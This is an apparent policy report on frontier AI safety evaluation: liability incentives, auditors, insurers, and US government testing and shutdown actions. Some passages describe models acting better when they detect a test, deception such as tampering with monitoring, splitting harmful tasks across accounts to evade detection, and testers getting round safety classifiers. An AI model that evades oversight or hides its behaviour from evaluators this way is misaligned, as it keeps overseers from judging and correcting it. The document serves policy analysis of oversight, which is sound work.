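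- β (beta) measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows. If β is 1, twice the data means half the accidents.

With β = 1, the target is the square root of bA/λ. Suppose bA is $1 million and a unit of data costs $100. The firm buys √10,000 = 100 units for $10,000 and has $10,000 in accident losses. If courts start awarding four times as much, b quadruples and the firm buys 200 units for $20,000. Its accidents halve, but its accident losses still rise to $20,000. Without the extra data, they would have risen to $40,000.

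So in this model the threat of lawsuits leads a firm to invest more, but each increase in the penalty has less effect than the last. With β = 1, a firm will invest ten times as much only if the penalty rises a hundredfold.

The provider's data reduce the amount the firm has to collect itself. They are less relevant to the firm's own customers, so n units from the provider count as only n^ρ of the firm's own, where ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 900 units from the provider count as 30 of the firm's own, and a firm with a target of 100 collects the other 70.

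Tsoy's first main result is that competition among client firms generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, and much of its gain is their loss. For example, for five firms selling similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's 0-to-1 similarity scale) with β = 1, the formulas give a target about 1.9 times the level that maximises industry profit.

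This lends the view some support, although the level that maximizes sellers' profits may be well below the level that is best for the public. Competition also lowers each firm's profits, which gives it less reason to invest. Tsoy finds that adding firms to the market lowers each firm's target.

The second main result is that the provider may underinvest. Its data make every client's product safer, but it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. For example, if the provider has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription and has a ρ of 0.5, it will collect only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid it to collect more, but they don't because each bargains separately. Often the shortfall wastes money without making the product less safe, because the clients make up the difference at greater expense.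 Still, OpenAI and Anthropic are providers in this model, so this less encouraging result is the one that applies to them.

Tsoy also considers what would happen if the provider were liable for accidents. If a law only moved some of the clients' liability to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost and safety spending would stay the same. Adding new liability would increase safety spending if more training could prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, spending might fall because the business would be less profitable.

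Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, so it was not designed to predict how much a company would spend to prevent an attack on a power grid. It covers only lower-impact errors whose rate falls smoothly as safety data grows, and it assumes that the client firms are alike and that no firm gains enough from AI to drive out the others. It fits problems such as bad medical advice or a chatbot that insults people, where accidents are common enough for a company to learn what they cost. The model is purely theoretical and uses no data on what companies spend.

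### Whether donors replace money that companies would have spent

If companies already have good reason to pay for safety, charitable donors may be wasting money when they fund the same work. Some advisers on AI safety funding argue this about research that would help a company sell its products. Tsoy does not discuss donors, but the same arithmetic applies. If a firm wants 100 units of safety data and a donor gives it 40, the firm collects only the other 60. At $100 a unit, the donor has saved the firm $4,000, and the product is no safer than it would have been without the donation.

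A more uncomfortable version of the argument is that research that prevents small accidents may delay the safety efforts those accidents would have prompted. Visible accidents make companies and governments more careful, as OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face breach illustrate. But accidents also hurt people, so welcoming them for their lessons would be hard to justify.

In practice, the replacement is probably incomplete. A donor can pay for work years before any company sees a use for it, or publish results that help developers who would have done nothing themselves. It also matters who does the work. A team that only needs a good score on a safety test may train the model to hide a problem, while researchers who are worried about the problem itself are more likely to notice. A donor who gave Tsoy's firm more than 100 units would also make its product safer.

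People who make this argument think companies will pay for product safety without help from donors, but they don't usually conclude that companies do enough. They think commercial incentives keep safety spending far too low for the worst risks, and they want donors to fund political campaigns or ambitious research that no company has much reason to support.

### Self-policing as American policy

The Trump administration has made a political version of this argument. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for government oversight of frontier AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours. A White House official, whom Curi does not name, responded that the companies have the most expertise and understand what the administration's voluntary framework requires. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said. The official also said that if the companies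 thought the situation was so dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, gave a similar answer. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if they wanted to. He objected to their requests for an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them form a cartel, and for an approval process that would override product liability. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline them. Constantin points out that Europe is also relying on liability, since from 9 December EU law will treat standalone software as a product subject to strict liability. But the EU also has its AI Act, so it does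 not rely on liability alone.

Republican leaders in Congress agreed with Sacks. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium on two television programmes the next morning and said that the companies have a corporate responsibility to make AI safe. Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

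The official was right that companies can slow down, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training runs without any law requiring it. It is harder to say whether they have reason to do so often enough, and the companies doubt it. On 30 November, VandeHei and Allen report, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Companies rarely ask for rules that would restrict them, so anyone who thinks their incentives are already sufficient has to explain these proposals.

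### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks's explanation is *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape their own regulation to serve their interests. He first accused Anthropic of this on 14 October 2025, when he wrote that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

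The economic argument is that the fixed costs of testing weigh more heavily on small companies. If mandatory testing cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that takes in $20 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process would require. Sacks returned to the subject after Amodei's November proposals. He said that large labs could absorb such costs, especially if they sold a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

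Sacks also worries about delay. In June 2026 he put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned against an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). By August he was calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation, but Sacks's concern is reasonable if his figures are right. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If China did not wait too, 90 days would be a third to a half of the lead.

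The fixed-cost argument is weaker against Anthropic's proposal. According to Quartz (2026), the framework Anthropic published in June would require independent testing only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The startup with $20 million in revenue would be exempt unless its research spending exceeded that threshold.

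In October Sacks objected to a newer bill, which he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about fixed computing thresholds, because computing gets cheaper and startups will be able to afford more. A revenue test like the June framework's would solve most of that problem. Sacks also conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so his disagreement is much smaller than his talk of capture suggests.

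VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. A rule that exempts small developers will miss some of these models, but extending it to startups will impose the burden that Sacks describes.

Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, his charge is an argument against one alternative to self-policing and does not show that self-policing works. A rule that enriches Anthropic can still protect the public. Large companies can also shape voluntary standards to suit themselves, as Sacks seems to recognise when he warns about a cartel.

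### What the view has to assume

The case is fairly strong for ordinary product errors, but national security evaluation covers rarer events, whose victims may have no dealings with the company.

Such an event would also hurt the company in some ways. If investigators traced a major cyberattack to its model, it could expect lawsuits, resignations and cancelled contracts, and the government might order it to withdraw the model. The legal costs are uncertain, however, and companies are trying to influence them. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic have supported opposing bills on liability for catastrophes caused by AI (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). A developer that expected the law to protect it from liability would have less reason to pay for tests that might prevent a catastrophe.

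The view therefore holds only if a danger to the nation is also a danger to the company. The danger to the company must also be large and clear enough for its managers to pay for the tests before anything has gone wrong.

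## The view that independent evaluators and insurers can do the checking

Some people doubt that managers will judge these dangers well but don't think government has to do the testing. They want independent auditors to check developers' safety claims, and insurers to charge developers annual premiums based on the damage they might cause. Government would supervise the auditors and perhaps make insurance compulsory, but private specialists would do most of the checking.

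Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest plan for independent auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that a developer in a hurry to release a model has reason to narrow its safety team's tests or rush the team's approval, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting manufacturers certify their own work. They also doubt that most governments could keep enough specialists or adapt quickly to new models, and they would rather not let any one institution control all AI oversight. Their main precedent is financial auditing, in which private firms examine a company's books under public rules. Several of the 48 authors work for evaluators or insurers that would gain business from the plan, though the paper discusses the plan's difficulties openly.

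### What an auditor would examine

A financial auditor reads records that the public cannot see and publishes an opinion on them. An AI auditor would do the same for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. These risks include both product safety and national security concerns.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can give a false picture of the developer. A company's public chatbot might be safe while its staff use a more dangerous model internally. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. It might secure its public service but leave its model weights easy to steal.

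Auditors would therefore look at a company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The hardware matters partly because it can reveal work the company has not mentioned. If a company's chips ran for 10 million hours and its declared projects account for 7 million, the auditor would want to know what the other 3 million were for.

The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far they can trust an audit:

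| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system with its filters on and off, and some internal documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months; a partial view inside several systems, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the areas sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
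| 3 (high) | Several years; a full view of every model, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

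At level 1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers get. Level 4 is meant for cases where the company might be trying hard to cheat, or where two rival countries need to verify an agreement.

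Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

The costs are small for a frontier developer, so the shortage of people is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people outside the companies evaluate frontier AI full-time. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20, while UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, so a good part of the existing expertise was already in government. Brundage and colleagues hope to find more auditors among academics and to combine small AI specialists with large accounting and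 security firms.

They also worry about who pays the auditors. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy. Other industries consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. That rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI, since an auditor with five clients paying equal fees gets 20 per cent from each. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay instead, but the authors don't choose between these options. They do want an official body that audits the auditors and can take away their credentials.

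### How an insurer could act as a regulator

An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to prevent it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when that reason is strong enough to make the world safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

Insurance can turn the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly bill. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that would use up a $2 billion policy. The insurer's expected payout is $20 million a year, and it will charge more than that to cover its expenses and uncertainty. If a new safeguard would halve the chance of an accident, the expected payout would fall by $10 million a year, and the insurer could offer the developer a lower premium for installing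 it, which would give the developer's managers a reason to act before anything has gone wrong.

Insurers can also inspect their clients, require particular safeguards as a condition of cover, turn away clients who are too dangerous, and refuse to pay if a client broke the terms. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect power plants, and it adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the US road safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

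But insurance can make people more careless, because someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Some insurers have also reduced their own losses without making anyone safer, for example by hiring lawyers who help a client hide damaging information after a cyberattack. Insurance improves safety overall only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages.

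Trout finds that insurers do best when they specialise and have a few large clients, because a thorough inspection is then worth its cost. Mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, have the best record. Too much competition can hurt, because an insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a cheaper rival. Clear, strict liability also helps, because insurers must then rely more on better safety and less on clever lawyers to reduce their losses.

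Frontier AI could meet most of these conditions, but Trout does not expect the market to produce suitable cover by itself. Optimistic founders are the least likely to buy enough insurance, and insurers dislike new risks with no record of past losses. Trout gathers from conversations with insurers that a few might offer cover of a few hundred million dollars at 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Probably no insurer would sell cover much above $500 million.

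For this reason Trout wants catastrophic cover to be mandatory. Trout argues that if the law made many AI firms buy about $100 million of general cover, insurers would exclude the worst catastrophes and learn about the other risks only as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries known as *captives*, which would do little to restrain them. Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, and would ban captives. The government would encourage these developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the developers did not.

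One objection is that nobody knows how to price such risks. Insurers have coped well with nuclear power, where they knew the dangers, but they did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. Trout replies that governments did not foresee these events either, and that an insurer can demand a safeguard without knowing exactly how much risk it removes, as cyber insurers do when they require a second proof of identity at login. This is a good answer where a safeguard is known to work, but a weaker one for a model that might escape its developer's control, because no insurer knows what to require.

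Brundage and colleagues, who include Trout, are more cautious. They think insurance is most plausible for the ordinary risks of using AI, and less plausible for the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models. If they are right, insurance is least suited to the risks that national security most needs it to cover.

Another worry is that successful private regulation would leave government with no expertise of its own. Trout accepts the danger but points out that insurers' standards sometimes become law, as happened with airbags.

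Two other gaps would remain even if insurers priced the risk better. A liability insurer pays only if a victim can show that the insured company was responsible, so an attack that investigators cannot trace to a model would cost the insurer nothing. If an attack did $100 billion of damage, a $2 billion policy would cover only 2% of it. Trout expects that beyond some level, larger damages would do little to increase companies' safety efforts. That would make the second gap less important, but nobody has measured where that level is for AI.

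### Whether evaluators are independent enough

Most criticism of evaluators' independence has been about METR. Curi reports that critics have singled out people there for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A spokesperson said he joined only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that former company employees are well placed to judge the companies' models.

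METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. AI companies do give it extensive free access to their models. Its rules were looser when its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from some of these employees and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

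METR refuses the companies' money but still depends on them for permission to test unreleased models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected a pilot assessment. It let companies withdraw silently, set a high bar for contesting the redactions they wanted, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission supports its critics' case more strongly than its staff's personal ties do.

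The terms have still improved since 2023. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR had too little access to evaluate the models properly, and a confidentiality agreement gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies.

A law requiring audits would only partly reduce this dependence. A developer could still pick the least troublesome auditor, and the other auditors would know it. Letting a regulator or an insurer choose the auditor would deal with that problem, and would probably be more useful than stricter rules about donations.

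### Time and access

Evaluators also complain that companies give them too little time and access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in summer 2026, some say they now get days to test a model before release, where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and hit its usage limit before they can finish a large test. Brundage and colleagues add that developers sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without warning when their servers are busy.

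Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks most of these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily. As a result, Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side". The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", to confirm a developer's results, test them by other methods or supply missing expertise. That wording lets developers decide when an assessment is appropriate.

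Good tests are expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test using serious unpublished flaws. Canal would have to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, and each flaw would lose its value once it became public.

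Even with more time, evaluators could still be misled, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need *white-box access*, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They can then look for the internal activity associated with detecting a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Evaluators with *black-box access* cannot do this, because they can only send questions and read the replies.

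The EU has partly addressed these complaints. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". But Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that nobody has agreed on what counts as sufficient.

### The risk of letting outsiders in

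Companies have a legitimate security reason to limit evaluators' access to their models. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts for their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and list seven ways that access could go wrong. An intruder could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its outputs, tamper with it, or learn how to get round its safeguards. The evaluator could also leak something by accident, have its login details stolen, or keep its access after the work is over.

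These risks grow as evaluators get deeper access. Someone who can only query a model cannot copy its weights, but an evaluator with full white-box access can, and so can a spy who breaks into the evaluator's computers. A hostile state might well find a non-profit with 20 staff an easier target than the developer. The access Apollo Research requests would make its tests most informative, but it is also the most dangerous to grant.

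Hurel and colleagues want to make outside testing safer so that there can be more of it, even though Google supported the RUSI project and has an interest in limiting outside access to its models. They recommend giving evaluators only the access a particular test needs, ending that access on a fixed date, and dividing responsibility for each precaution between developer and evaluator.

Evaluators already take some precautions of this kind. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, or inside a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer where they can run tests without being able to take the model away. As of January 2026,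 Anthropic and UK AISI had tried such an enclave only with small systems that were not in commercial use. These measures may be enough against ordinary criminals, but it is much less certain that they would stop a determined intelligence service.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

Many researchers test a developer's public product without an agreement with the developer. The terms of use often forbid attempts to defeat the product's safeguards, so these researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued.

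Some useful tests require breaking an AI company's rules. For instance, attackers have split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. To find out whether a company would notice this, a researcher has to do the same without warning the company, which might treat those accounts differently if it knew about the test.

Brundage and colleagues propose a *safe harbour*, a rule that would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Researchers would qualify only if they reported flaws responsibly and did not steal or misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise this protection in their own terms of service without waiting for a law, as many software companies do for people who report security flaws.

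Auditors might also need protection from lawsuits. A developer could sue over a critical report that lowered its share price, and a small auditor might decline to audit the most dangerous models to avoid that risk. But overly broad protection could leave the victims of an accident with nobody to sue, so Brundage and colleagues want it to be narrow.

A safe harbour makes security harder, because a company monitoring its accounts cannot easily tell a researcher imitating an attacker from a real attacker. It would have to block both and decide afterwards who deserved protection.

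### What private evaluators lack for national security work

Even a well-paid auditor with plenty of time and full access would have trouble judging some national security threats. Most private evaluators' staff have no security clearance, so they cannot see classified information about what adversaries can already do. Brundage and colleagues accept that level 4 audits would probably need government involvement, partly for access to such information, and might need auditors with clearances.

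Private evaluators also cannot force developers to cooperate. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. They knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before release. Governments could refuse to buy AI from developers that had not passed an audit, but this would not affect a company with no interest in government contracts. Only a law could require every developer in a country to cooperate, and no American or European law applies to a Chinese laboratory that does no business in the United States or Europe.

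The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a partial solution for the United States. It objects that Executive Order 14409 has the NSA's director both set the classified threshold and decide which models pass it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres for government agencies under long-term contracts. The Federation's candidates include the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE.

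These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience working with the agencies concerned. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services that outside assessors have checked. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the extra step would take time and resources, and the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before its first release to selected partners.

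The proposal deals well with the problems of clearances and developer funding. It does less for independence from government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose assessors it already pays. The centres would also see only the models that developers chose to hand over.

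## The view that government must do national security evaluation

Those who want government to do national security evaluation usually start by pointing out that it can pass a law requiring developers to hand over their models, and that it already employs people with the security clearances most private evaluators lack.

Supporters of this view also cite accountability. A company that decides it can tolerate a small chance of a catastrophe is deciding for millions of people who had no say, whereas officials answer to voters, legislators and courts, at least in principle. Government can also act on what it finds. If a test shows that a model can break into the software that runs power stations, officials can warn the operators, ask the developer to wait, or stop the release if the law allows it.

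Supporters disagree about how much power government needs. Some want agencies to test only the models that companies volunteer, while others want compulsory tests and the power to block a release. The United States tried a mixture of the two in 2026, and several supporters of government testing criticised how their government did it.

### What agencies know

The NSA collects the information about adversaries' existing abilities that an evaluator needs to measure uplift. It also breaks into foreign networks itself, so its staff know from experience which parts of an attack are difficult. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the agency is experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of US military networks and to find out whether the model can spot weaknesses in networks belonging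 to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A private evaluator could not lawfully run the tests on foreign networks, which are a more realistic measure of what a model would add to a professional hacking team than a set of practice tasks.

Some of the companies' own security experts want government help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, concludes that AI developers face threats from foreign states that no single company can handle. It recommends that government share classified intelligence about those threats with developers. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and governments and could profit from several of the paper's other recommendations.

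An intelligence agency will probably withhold some of its most useful information from AI companies, even if their staff have clearances and regular briefings, because revealing what an adversary can do may also reveal how the agency found out. Only the agency's own staff can build that information into a test, so sharing intelligence with companies probably would not remove the need for government testing.

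### The nuclear example

The law is especially strict about nuclear weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design them is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person is a private researcher with no access to government files. A company therefore cannot simply write nuclear weapons questions with correct answers and test its chatbot on them. Staff without clearances would also struggle to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

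Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

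After a year of this testing, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a classifier to recognise dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. According to Anthropic, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish an attempt to develop a weapon from a conversation about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they used it to build a classifier that works in real time.

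The NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets and Anthropic did not want to show the NNSA its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and tested it again.

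In the preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so if there were 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless conversations would have a one in five chance of flagging none out of 80 (0.98^80 ≈ 0.20). The test was therefore too small to rule out a false alarm rate that would be troublesome in real use, where almost every conversation is harmless.

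The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on some of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running.

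The NNSA's work with Anthropic is good evidence that a company can need knowledge that only government has. But the NNSA also needed Anthropic's engineers and user traffic, so the case supports a partnership better than it supports leaving evaluation entirely to government. Nuclear weapons are also an extreme case, because governments have controlled the knowledge since the 1940s. Much of what an evaluator needs to know about biology or software flaws is in published papers or known to people at private companies.

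### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI tests models for a wider range of dangers under voluntary agreements. It made its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

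By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST says that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. NIST did not list the evaluations in the announcement, so it is hard to judge from the number how thorough they were.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) provides better evidence of what government testers contribute. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that guard its models against misuse, models with protections ranging from none to the full set, and internal documents explaining how the safeguards worked. The teams were in touch daily at critical times. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, and one was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned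 the system instead of patching the flaw.

Anthropic credits the institutes' expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out who might attack a system and how. But these discoveries seem to have come mainly from skill, persistence and unusually good access. A private evaluator with the same access might have made some of them.

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American institute in 2023, thinks it started with the wrong approach. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues that evaluators should work inside and alongside the companies, and that the original team had neither the money nor the access to do so. Taylor compares AI testing with chipmaking, where measuring at each stage lets a manufacturer find the step that went wrong while it can still fix it, instead of learning only at the end that a batch has failed.

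CAISI lost influence in June 2026, when officials told it to pause its public reports. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Gizmodo. Some people in the administration thought a new executive order was giving another group the work CAISI already did. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the pause.

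### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Much of the order is about defending government networks and repairing vulnerable software. Its third section gave officials 60 days to set up the process for testing models.

The Federal Register text first requires the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, working with other offices, to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials.

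If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". For example, if a company planned to give a new model to selected banks and electricity companies on 1 October, the government could start testing it on 1 September. The company and the government would choose the partners together, so that operators of important systems could use the model to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

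Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Thirty days is long enough to run many automated cyber tests but probably too short for a careful experiment to measure uplift.

The section ends by saying that it cannot be used to authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without relying on an existing law or getting a new one from Congress. The clause also limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. It does not rule out using other laws to keep a model off the market.

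The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, found another gap. The 30 days come before a planned release, so a company could keep a powerful model for its own use and never submit it. The institute wants developers to disclose any system that reaches the relevant capability level, whatever its stage of development. This is a practical concern because the model involved in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was unreleased.

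### The June shutdown

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the government used a different law against Anthropic. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives a detailed account. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. About 24 hours later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world.

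The restriction covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly establish each user's nationality. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days.

Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One. The order, which was meant to protect national security, interrupted the agency's national security work with the model.

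The public still does not know how serious Amazon's finding was, whether anyone else confirmed it, or how much chance Anthropic had to respond. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had not based it on formal tests or an agreed threshold for what is too dangerous to release. The government may have had a good technical case, but it has not published one.

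The legal case for the order was uncertain. Lutnick relied on export law, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Harvard Law Review calls this a "strained fit" for a model that runs on American servers. In Rasser's summary of its analysis, a foreign user who types a question receives an answer, but the software never leaves the country. The Commerce Department might have had a stronger case if model weights had been on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had withdrawn the rule that would have added them. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to challenge the order.

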